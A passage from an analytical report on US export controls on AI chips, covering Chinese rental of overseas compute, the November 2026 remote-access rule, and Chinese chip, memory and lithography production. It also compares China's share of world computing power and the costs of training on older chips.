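|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Brisbane, Australia | A company in Beijing | More than 300 servers, or about 2,400 H100s |
| June 2025 | Malaysia | An unnamed Chinese AI developer | About 300 servers |
| November 2025 | Jakarta, Indonesia | INF Tech, of Shanghai | About 2,300 Blackwell processors |
| December 2025 | Osaka, Japan | Tencent | Most of 15,000 Blackwell processors |
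| March 2026 | Malaysia | ByteDance (planned) | About 36,000 Blackwell processors |

If the unnamed developer's servers held eight H100s each, the five deals, if completed in full, would total about 126,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11 percent of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, a count that excludes rented chips. In under two years, the deals grew from a few hundred servers to a plan for tens of thousands of processors.

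The full total must be larger, though nobody has published a good count. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant sites in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, became a key source of computing power for China's leading developers.

The unnamed developer's case shows how little has to cross a border to train a model abroad. Its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to bring back only a few hundred gigabytes, including the trained model's parameters.

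### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its answer on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It has three main requirements:

| Situation | What the rule requires | Main exemption |
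|---|---|---|
| Chips bound for a data center abroad that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | A license, whichever country the data center is in | Commercial recommender systems |
| Chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | A license, whoever the data center's customers are | Companies with headquarters in the United States, subject to monthly reports |
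| A data center that was already supplying that much to Chinese companies | A license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 | |

"Chinese companies" here includes foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban renting outright.

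The American exemption lets an American cloud company ship chips to its own data center in Johor without the country license, but the company still needs a license if it plans to rent a large amount of that computing power to ByteDance.

What counts as a large amount is anything above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips involved. Using the TPP of each chip:

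12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Every deal in the table of rentals exceeds this limit if it went ahead as reported. The Brisbane servers are about three times the limit, and ByteDance's plan is more than a hundred times the limit.

The limit is low for a frontier developer. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit leaves more room for smaller projects. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 chips could supply in about five months.

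The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises clients that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as one system. The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian company that bought its chips for local customers needs a license if it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it wasn't part of the original sale.

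AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. The official text is less direct: it regulates the supply and transfer of chips, and uses the renting as a reason to require a license. A data center that keeps its Chinese customers without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but less so if it already has all it wants.

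The new control doesn't seem to cover chips in the United States, because selling them to an American data center isn't an export. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

The exemption for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, may be hard to police. The bureau considers these systems a lesser threat to national security. But ByteDance runs one of the world's largest and also develops language models, and the same chips can be used for both.

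The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get advanced chips made abroad. It leaves fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a designer's chip isn't a restricted AI processor. This restriction might have helped catch the order through which Huawei got dies made by TSMC.

### The rule it replaced

The new rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. That rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have faced few limits, while most other countries would each have been limited to about 50,000 H100s over several years, with more allowed for approved data centers.

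The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it, but the replacement took eighteen months. AsiaOne's report attributes the large number of chips that reached data centers with Chinese customers to that delay. The diffusion rule would probably have slowed the trade, but it would also have rationed chips for many countries' own companies. The new rule targets Chinese customers much more directly.

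The repeal also removed a control on model weights, or parameters. The diffusion rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad with American technology (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It might have required a Chinese developer to get a license before taking such a model home from Malaysia. This would have been very hard to enforce, and a developer could have avoided it by publishing the model. Still, the United States has now tightened control over the chips while giving up its only export control on the models trained on them.

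### Reactions, and a bill in the Senate

Tao reports that China's Ministry of Commerce objected the day after the rule came out, saying it interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Singapore's government said it was studying the details. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom.

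Companies have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some sellers have told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) that they will get no chips if *any* of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule permits rentals below the threshold, but a seller that might lose its own supply has good reason to be overcautious.

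The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But AI chips are so scarce that their owners can probably find other customers.

The rule may still change, since the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The government can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

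Congress has been working on a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, instead of through the shipment of chips, so the rules could apply to data centers in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act as pending on December 4, 2026. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

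### What a cloud company can see

The new rule requires data centers to investigate their customers and anyone who owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. How well this works depends on what the data centers can observe.

The number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental set a ceiling on the training that customer can do:

operations ≤ number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per chip per second

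A customer with 2,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations. The cloud company can therefore rule out a 10²⁶-operation run on those chips without looking at any data.

Network traffic and electricity use can also suggest what kind of job is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips work almost constantly and exchange data at regular intervals. Chips that answer users' questions are usually busier at some times of day than others and send more traffic to the outside world. These patterns are harder to interpret when a customer runs several jobs at once, and some kinds of training look much like answering questions.

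Cloud companies can't easily see what customers do with rented chips. A customer who rents whole machines usually controls the software on them and can encrypt the data. Many cloud companies also promise not to look, which is a large part of why businesses trust them. So a company may be able to tell that a customer is training a big model, but not what the model is for.

Looking up a shell company's registration reveals little, because the company can have a local address, local directors and a bank account. In the case of the suitcases, the Chinese developer first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its resellers began checking customers more carefully, the Malaysian data center asked the developer to use a local company instead. The developer registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

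The data center's operator seems to have known who its customer was and helped make the paperwork look better, so a lack of information had little to do with that failure. A more determined cloud company would ask who pays the bills, who gives the instructions and why a new firm with no products needs thousands of chips. But it would have to turn away revenue if it disliked the answers.

Even an honest cloud company has difficulty detecting split orders, in which a customer rents a modest number of chips from each of several companies, because it doesn't know about the other orders. The rule counts linked data centers together but doesn't appear to do so for unrelated ones. Splitting a large training run this way makes it less efficient because the chips can't exchange data quickly. Slow data exchange matters much less for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and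 serve its own users.

Only someone who sees all the orders can add them up. Cloud companies have no system like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, whose members notify each other when they refuse an export, and competitors would be reluctant to share their customer lists. The monthly reports from American companies in the five named countries could show the US government some of the orders.

### Switching off a customer

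Renting appeals to a government that wants to keep some control, because a customer can be cut off. A supplier that regrets shipping uranium, by contrast, has to ask for it back. Parekh argues that the Malaysian route was largely a system Washington had chosen, and for good reasons. Chinese developers paid for American technology, and the hardware stayed in a country where the United States had some influence.

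However, the customer can copy the model before losing access to the chips. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up 671 gigabytes and fits on one hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to China in about nine minutes. Developers also save copies of a model during training in case the machines fail. A customer that lost access halfway through could continue elsewhere from the latest copy, if it could find enough chips.

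Cutting off a customer therefore does little about models it has already trained, though it slows down the next one. The effect is more immediate for a company that runs its models on rented chips, because a service with millions of users needs computing power every day. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the rule by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If they do, the United States would lose some influence over their training but keep more over their foreign business.

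The US government can't cut off a customer's access to rented chips itself, however. In Malaysia, that decision belongs to the data center's owner, who may prefer to keep a good customer. Washington can only threaten to withhold the owner's next chips or blacklist the company, and those threats work best while American chips remain much better than the alternatives.

Renting is clearly safer for the United States than selling the same chips to China, where nobody outside the country can switch them off. Whether it is safer than refusing to rent depends on what Chinese customers would do instead. Some would make do with less computing power, while others would turn to smugglers, who already do a lot of business. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough power for a million H100s, at roughly 1.5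 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling.

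## Chinese production of chips, memory and machines

Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips still come from TSMC, so a Chinese company that uses them depends on the same chokepoints as everyone else. To end that dependence, China needs its own fabs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and eventually lithography machines. It is furthest along with fabs, followed by HBM and then lithography machines.

### Fine lines from coarse light

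Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, three years after the Netherlands stopped exports of EUV machines to China. SMIC made the chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines, using multi-patterning.

In a single exposure, an immersion machine can't print features smaller than about 36 nm, even with k₁ at its limit of 0.25. Counting one line and one gap, a pattern of parallel lines can repeat every 72 nm at best. The tightest lines on a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm, so the fab splits them between two masks:

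1. It prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches them.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh photoresist.
3. It prints the missing lines in the gaps with the second mask, and etches those.

The second exposure has to place its lines exactly midway between those of the first. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide and the second exposure is off by 2.4 nm, one gap shrinks to 17.6 nm and the next grows to 22.4 nm. This is why the Dutch and American rules sort machines by overlay, the accuracy with which they align one exposure to another.

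Fabs can avoid some of the alignment problems by printing temporary lines, coating their sides with a thin film and then removing the lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, and repeating the process gives four. It takes fewer precise exposures but much more deposition and etching.

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need this treatment, according to AEI. It estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as much immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC, which has EUV. SMIC's 5 nm process reportedly costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 60 percent, each working chip would cost SMIC more than four times as much at the 20 percent yield.

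China has enough DUV machines for now. One machine can make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year if it never stops. The 90 or so that Chinese buyers got in 2024 could make 216 million passes, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each. Machines do stop, and many of these print older chips, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's entire 2026 capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at only about 60,000 wafers a month, or 720,000 a year. A ban on selling China more of these machines would probably take years to reduce its output of AI chips.

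Yield is a bigger problem, and Huawei has designed around it. Its 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of size by assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's small phone processors work. In the simple yield formula, that means 0.26 fatal defects per square centimeter, which gives:

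| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 |

One wafer would yield enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven of the older processors. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 25 per wafer, that would take about 43,000 wafers, or three weeks of SMIC's advanced capacity. The same capacity must also supply phone processors and AI chips from Huawei's rival Cambricon, which hoped to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even so, SMIC seems able to make dies for more AI processors than Huawei can finish.

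### Weaker chips, and fewer of them

Epoch's central estimates for 2026 put Huawei's computing output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's:

| 2026 production | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best processor, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though the 950DT's memory is slightly faster. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach a factor of 17.5 in 2027. The first Ascend that should come close to Nvidia's B200, a 2024 chip, is due in late 2028.

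Part of the gap comes from the fabs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects that twofold difference to last until at least 2030.

The Ascend looks better when price is taken into account. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, but the 950DT provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar.

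Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers are buying all the ones it makes, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The price of the 950PR, a version with slower memory, has risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce.

### Joining them together

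Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more processors. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system has 72 processors. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, so:

relative speed = (384 ÷ 72) × ⅓ ≈ 1.8

Huawei's system is therefore faster on paper, though it uses more than five times as many chips. Any of its processors can exchange data with any other at full speed. That isn't possible in the much larger 8,192-processor system Huawei planned for the end of 2026, which has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 processors in each rack. Data moving between pods shares links that can get congested, so performance will depend on software that keeps the heaviest traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

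Huawei's software has been a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek optimized its next major model, V4, for Ascend and released a preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that this could mean the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only the lighter work that follows. Huawei didn't specify which.

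Weak chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with roughly 1.5 for a real H100 including cooling. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries.

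### Memory is the tighter limit

Huawei can't get enough HBM for its processors. Epoch estimated where the memory in its 2026 chips comes from:

| Processor | Chips | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled before the controls, or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
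| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. Until now, the stockpile has hidden much of the effect of the US controls on HBM. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Without HBM, the 950PR reads only 1.6 trillion bytes a second from memory, compared with 4 trillion for the 950DT, which uses the same dies. Running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the 950PR could generate about 23 tokens a second for a single user, while the 950DT could generate 57. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little reading from memory.

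Epoch, using SemiAnalysis figures, puts CXMT's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, though TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the generation just before HBM4.

ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* predicts that the DRAM dies, the base die and the packaging will each hold CXMT back at a different generation of HBM. The base die could be a problem at HBM4, because SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, while CXMT would presumably have to turn to SMIC.

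If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap between its output and Nvidia's would break down like this:

gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory is the current limit on Chinese output. China should have far more of it by 2028, but the processors that use it will be much further behind Nvidia's. In that case, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling memory could raise that share, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

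Forecasts of Chinese production may be wrong, since SMIC's 7 nm chips surprised most experts in 2022 and nobody outside CXMT knows its HBM yields. Epoch also modeled 2030 under generous assumptions, including 18 times as much Chinese HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Even then, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which Nvidia may produce in six to nine weeks of 2028.

### Five lithography machines a year

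Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. The target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130, James (2026) reported in August in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At five a year, China would need almost 70 years to replace the 343 immersion machines it has bought from ASML.

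A UBS analyst thinks Chinese companies may be making lithography machines in large numbers in two to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. He compares their lithography with ASML's in 2004. Chinese companies are much stronger in other chipmaking equipment. Naura and AMEC, for example, already mass-produce good tools for etching and deposition.

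China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it had made no chips as of August 2026. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 5 nm chips with EUV in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027, which now looks far too optimistic.

In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024 with roots at Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype EUV light source, an important part of a lithography machine. The source works on the same principle as ASML's, and the company says 90 percent of its components are Chinese. It produces a little over 15 watts. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) (in Hungarian), so Langdao's is about 6 percent as powerful as those.

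The photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source prints more slowly. If exposure time were the only limit, a machine that printed 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source would print seven or eight with Langdao's. Langdao's source uses a 1,000-watt laser. To produce 250 watts at the same efficiency, it would need a laser of nearly 17,000 watts, and the parts around the plasma would have to survive the extra heat and debris. The company says its source can run continuously for more than 100 hours, but a chip factory needs one that runs for months.

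Exhibition staff estimated that mass production of Langdao's EUV light source was three to five years away, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). A complete EUV machine also needs mirrors like those from Zeiss, a vacuum system and stages that position the wafer to within a nanometer or two.

Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He adds that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and that he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

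### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 percent, mainly because they count different things:

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with known Chinese owners (Epoch AI) | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| The same, plus Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips | 1.78 million | 9% |
| All computing power China can use, including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 14% |

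The last figure, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI separately estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States. Roughly a tenth seems a fair estimate for chips inside China.

China's 9 percent share of the world's AI computing power has probably fallen in 2026. Nvidia alone will make more computing power this year than the whole world had at the end of 2025. To maintain its share against Nvidia's output alone, China would have to add about 2 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei will make fewer than 900,000. More than a million would have to come from smuggled chips, licensed H200s and other Chinese designers, plus enough to match the growth of Google's and Amazon's own chips.

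### One well-supplied developer

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the best American developers. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many warheads as its rival. National share may therefore be the wrong measure. The paper projected that China would have 4.6 to 4.8 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. These counts overstate China's position because many of the chips are weak. Still, a country with over a million H100-equivalents could easily put 100,000 in one building, about the size of the largest American training cluster when CSIS was writing.

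DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). They would equal about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger has now. But 160,000 is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other Chinese developers would have to wait.

American clusters have meanwhile grown much larger. Horinger is one of China's biggest AI data centers, yet it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found from satellite images and public records. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100-equivalent, which may be generous for Huawei's chips, the two compare like this:

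| Training run | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 36 days | 2.5 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1 year | 25 days |

Concentrating chips therefore lets a Chinese developer compete on a training run of 10²⁶ operations but not on one ten times larger. CSIS similarly thinks China can assemble competitive clusters in the near term but will no longer be able to if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030.

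China's best models of late 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, are some months behind the best American ones. This gap supports CSIS's view, because Huawei's chips are about four years behind and China has perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power. The gap is much weaker evidence about Chinese hardware, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them and can learn from published American research.

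The shortage may have more effect on how many people a company can serve. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and weaker demand for paid software in China could explain some of the gap. But putting all the chips into one developer's training cluster would not help companies that need computing power to answer customers' questions.

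### How long a substitute takes

The Soviet Union overcame the Anglo-American hold on uranium in about four years. For chips, the answer depends on how good the substitute has to be:

| Substitute | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet uranium supply and first bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Chinese 7 nm chips without EUV | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |
| ASML's EUV machine for volume production | 1998 | 2018 | 20 |
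| A Chinese EUV machine for volume production | 2019 | Probably after 2030 | More than 11 |

China made its first 7 nm chips without EUV three years after the Dutch cut off EUV exports, which is less time than the Soviet Union took to test a nuclear bomb. SMIC had been working toward 7 nm before the cutoff, so three years, if anything, understates how long the work took. Still, the case shows that a capable country can quickly find a poor substitute for a chokepoint technology.

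Although the Soviet Union's substitute ore was expensive, the bomb worked just as well. But expensive, slow chips leave China with less computing power for every year it relies on them, so even a leaky EUV chokepoint can hold for much longer than the uranium one did.

If Chinese lithography is where ASML's was in 2004 and advances at the same pace, China will have an EUV machine ready for mass production in 2040. A latecomer should be faster, especially when its government will pay for failures that a private company couldn't afford. Halving the time gives 2033, which is a guess, but it falls between Epoch's view that Chinese EUV probably won't arrive before 2030 and the doubts of the experts in Jo's article.

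### Have the controls sped China up?

Critics say the controls push China to replace American technology sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. But Chinese production might have grown quickly without the controls.

China's effort was already under way in 2014, when it set up a state investment fund for chips, the "Big Fund", with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion. The memory maker CXMT dates from 2016, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018.

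The size of these rounds doesn't settle the matter. The third was 69 percent larger than the second, which was 47 percent larger than the first, so spending grew somewhat faster after the 2022 controls. But the second came five months after the United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and may have been partly a response to American pressure. Only the 2014 round and the founding of CXMT clearly came before that pressure. They show that China already wanted its own chip industry before anyone restricted its access to foreign technology, though perhaps less urgently.

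The controls probably affected Huawei's customer base more than its funding. Before them, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Now many have to use it, and Huawei can fix the faults they find. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way.

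The same controls have kept the best machines out of Chinese fabs. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine before the Dutch stopped exports, and without the controls it would probably own several by now, make denser chips and have better yields. China would then produce more computing power but depend more on ASML. So the controls have probably slowed China's chip production and sped up its replacement of foreign machines and software. Pakistan's engineers similarly had to make centrifuge parts they would rather have bought.

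This also bears on whether selling Nvidia chips to China would hold Huawei back. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that it wouldn't, because equipment controls limit how much Huawei can make and Beijing can always order Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips. Events in 2026 fit that view, since Huawei has raised its prices and has no chips to spare for export. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American chips mostly add to China's total computing power. They could start to take customers from Huawei later in the decade, if CXMT supplies enough memory for Huawei to make so many chips that it has to compete for buyers.

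## Older chips and decentralized training

A developer that can't get enough modern chips, or can't put them all in one building, can still train a large model. It can use a larger number of older chips, or link chips at several sites for one training run.

### More chips instead of better ones

The size of a training run is the product of four things:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × utilization × seconds

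A chip's utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below one, partly because chips spend some time waiting for data.

In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Suppose another developer wants to match it in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

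number of H100s = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 146,000

The same calculation for other Nvidia chips gives:

| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 trillion | 64,000 | 64 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | 146,000 | 102 MW |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 464,000 | 186 MW |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 1.16 million | 347 MW |

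The developer needs 3.2 times as many chips and 1.8 times as much power with A100s as with H100s. That makes the project bigger and more expensive, but the equation doesn't rule it out. Kemp similarly pointed out that a program that can't build fast centrifuges can build a larger number of slow ones.

The table understates the older chips' disadvantage. It assumes that all four types reach 40 percent utilization, although a larger number of chips must exchange more data. The H100 can also train twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, while the A100 has no 8-bit format well suited to training.

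In mid-2026, renting an A100 cost as little as $1.25 an hour and renting a server with eight B200s cost about $50, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. A B200 is about 7.2 times as fast as an A100 for five times the price, so each operation costs about 44 percent more on the A100. A company would rather avoid that extra cost. A government that badly wanted the model could pay it, but would have more trouble finding 464,000 A100s.

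The developer could also train for nine months, which would require only about 170,000 A100s. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than that rarely make economic sense because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, but a developer with no prospect of better chips has less reason to wait.

Better algorithms also help owners of old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 464,000 A100s today would take about 52,000 in two years, although the best models would also have improved by then.

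Older chips also depend on less of the supply chain. TSMC made the A100 on a 7 nm process and the V100 on a 12 nm process, both without EUV machines, and SMIC makes chips for Huawei without them too. But the A100 and V100 still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The V100's total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000 is below the US export limits for China, unlike the A100's.

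### How long old chips last

When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips developed faults at a rate of about 9 percent a year, which gives a rough idea of how quickly chips fail. At that rate, 62 percent of a stock would still work after five years if every fault were permanent. Old chips may fail more often than Meta's new ones, though.

Most owners retire chips before they break. In 2025 the big American cloud companies depreciated their servers over roughly five or six years. That period is an accounting estimate, and customers were still paying to use A100s six years after the chip's launch. A cloud company replaces a working chip when a newer one would earn more from the same space and electricity. A buyer cut off from newer chips has no such reason to replace its old ones and can run them until they fail. It may also be able to buy chips that others retire.

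Faults are a bigger nuisance in a large cluster, because one broken chip can stop all the others:

time between faults in the cluster = time between faults per chip ÷ number of chips

At Meta's rate, 146,000 H100s would have a fault every 40 minutes and 464,000 A100s every 13 minutes.

### Why training usually stays in one place

A model learns from its training data in batches. After each batch, the chips adjust the model's parameters slightly and share the result, often several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism:

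1. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch.
2. Each group works out a gradient, which gives the change to every parameter that would reduce the model's errors on that part.
3. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

The trouble is the size of the gradient, which has one number for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, a fast connection for a business, sending it once takes:

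2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

The chips might need only a few seconds to process the batch. Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 235,000 updates. A 27-minute wait after each update would add up to 12 years of waiting. Epoch estimates that training V3 this way over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

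Links inside a data center are thousands of times faster than links between distant sites, so developers keep their chips together. But if distant sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the average delay would fall from 1,600 seconds a step to 3.2.

### How DiLoCo works

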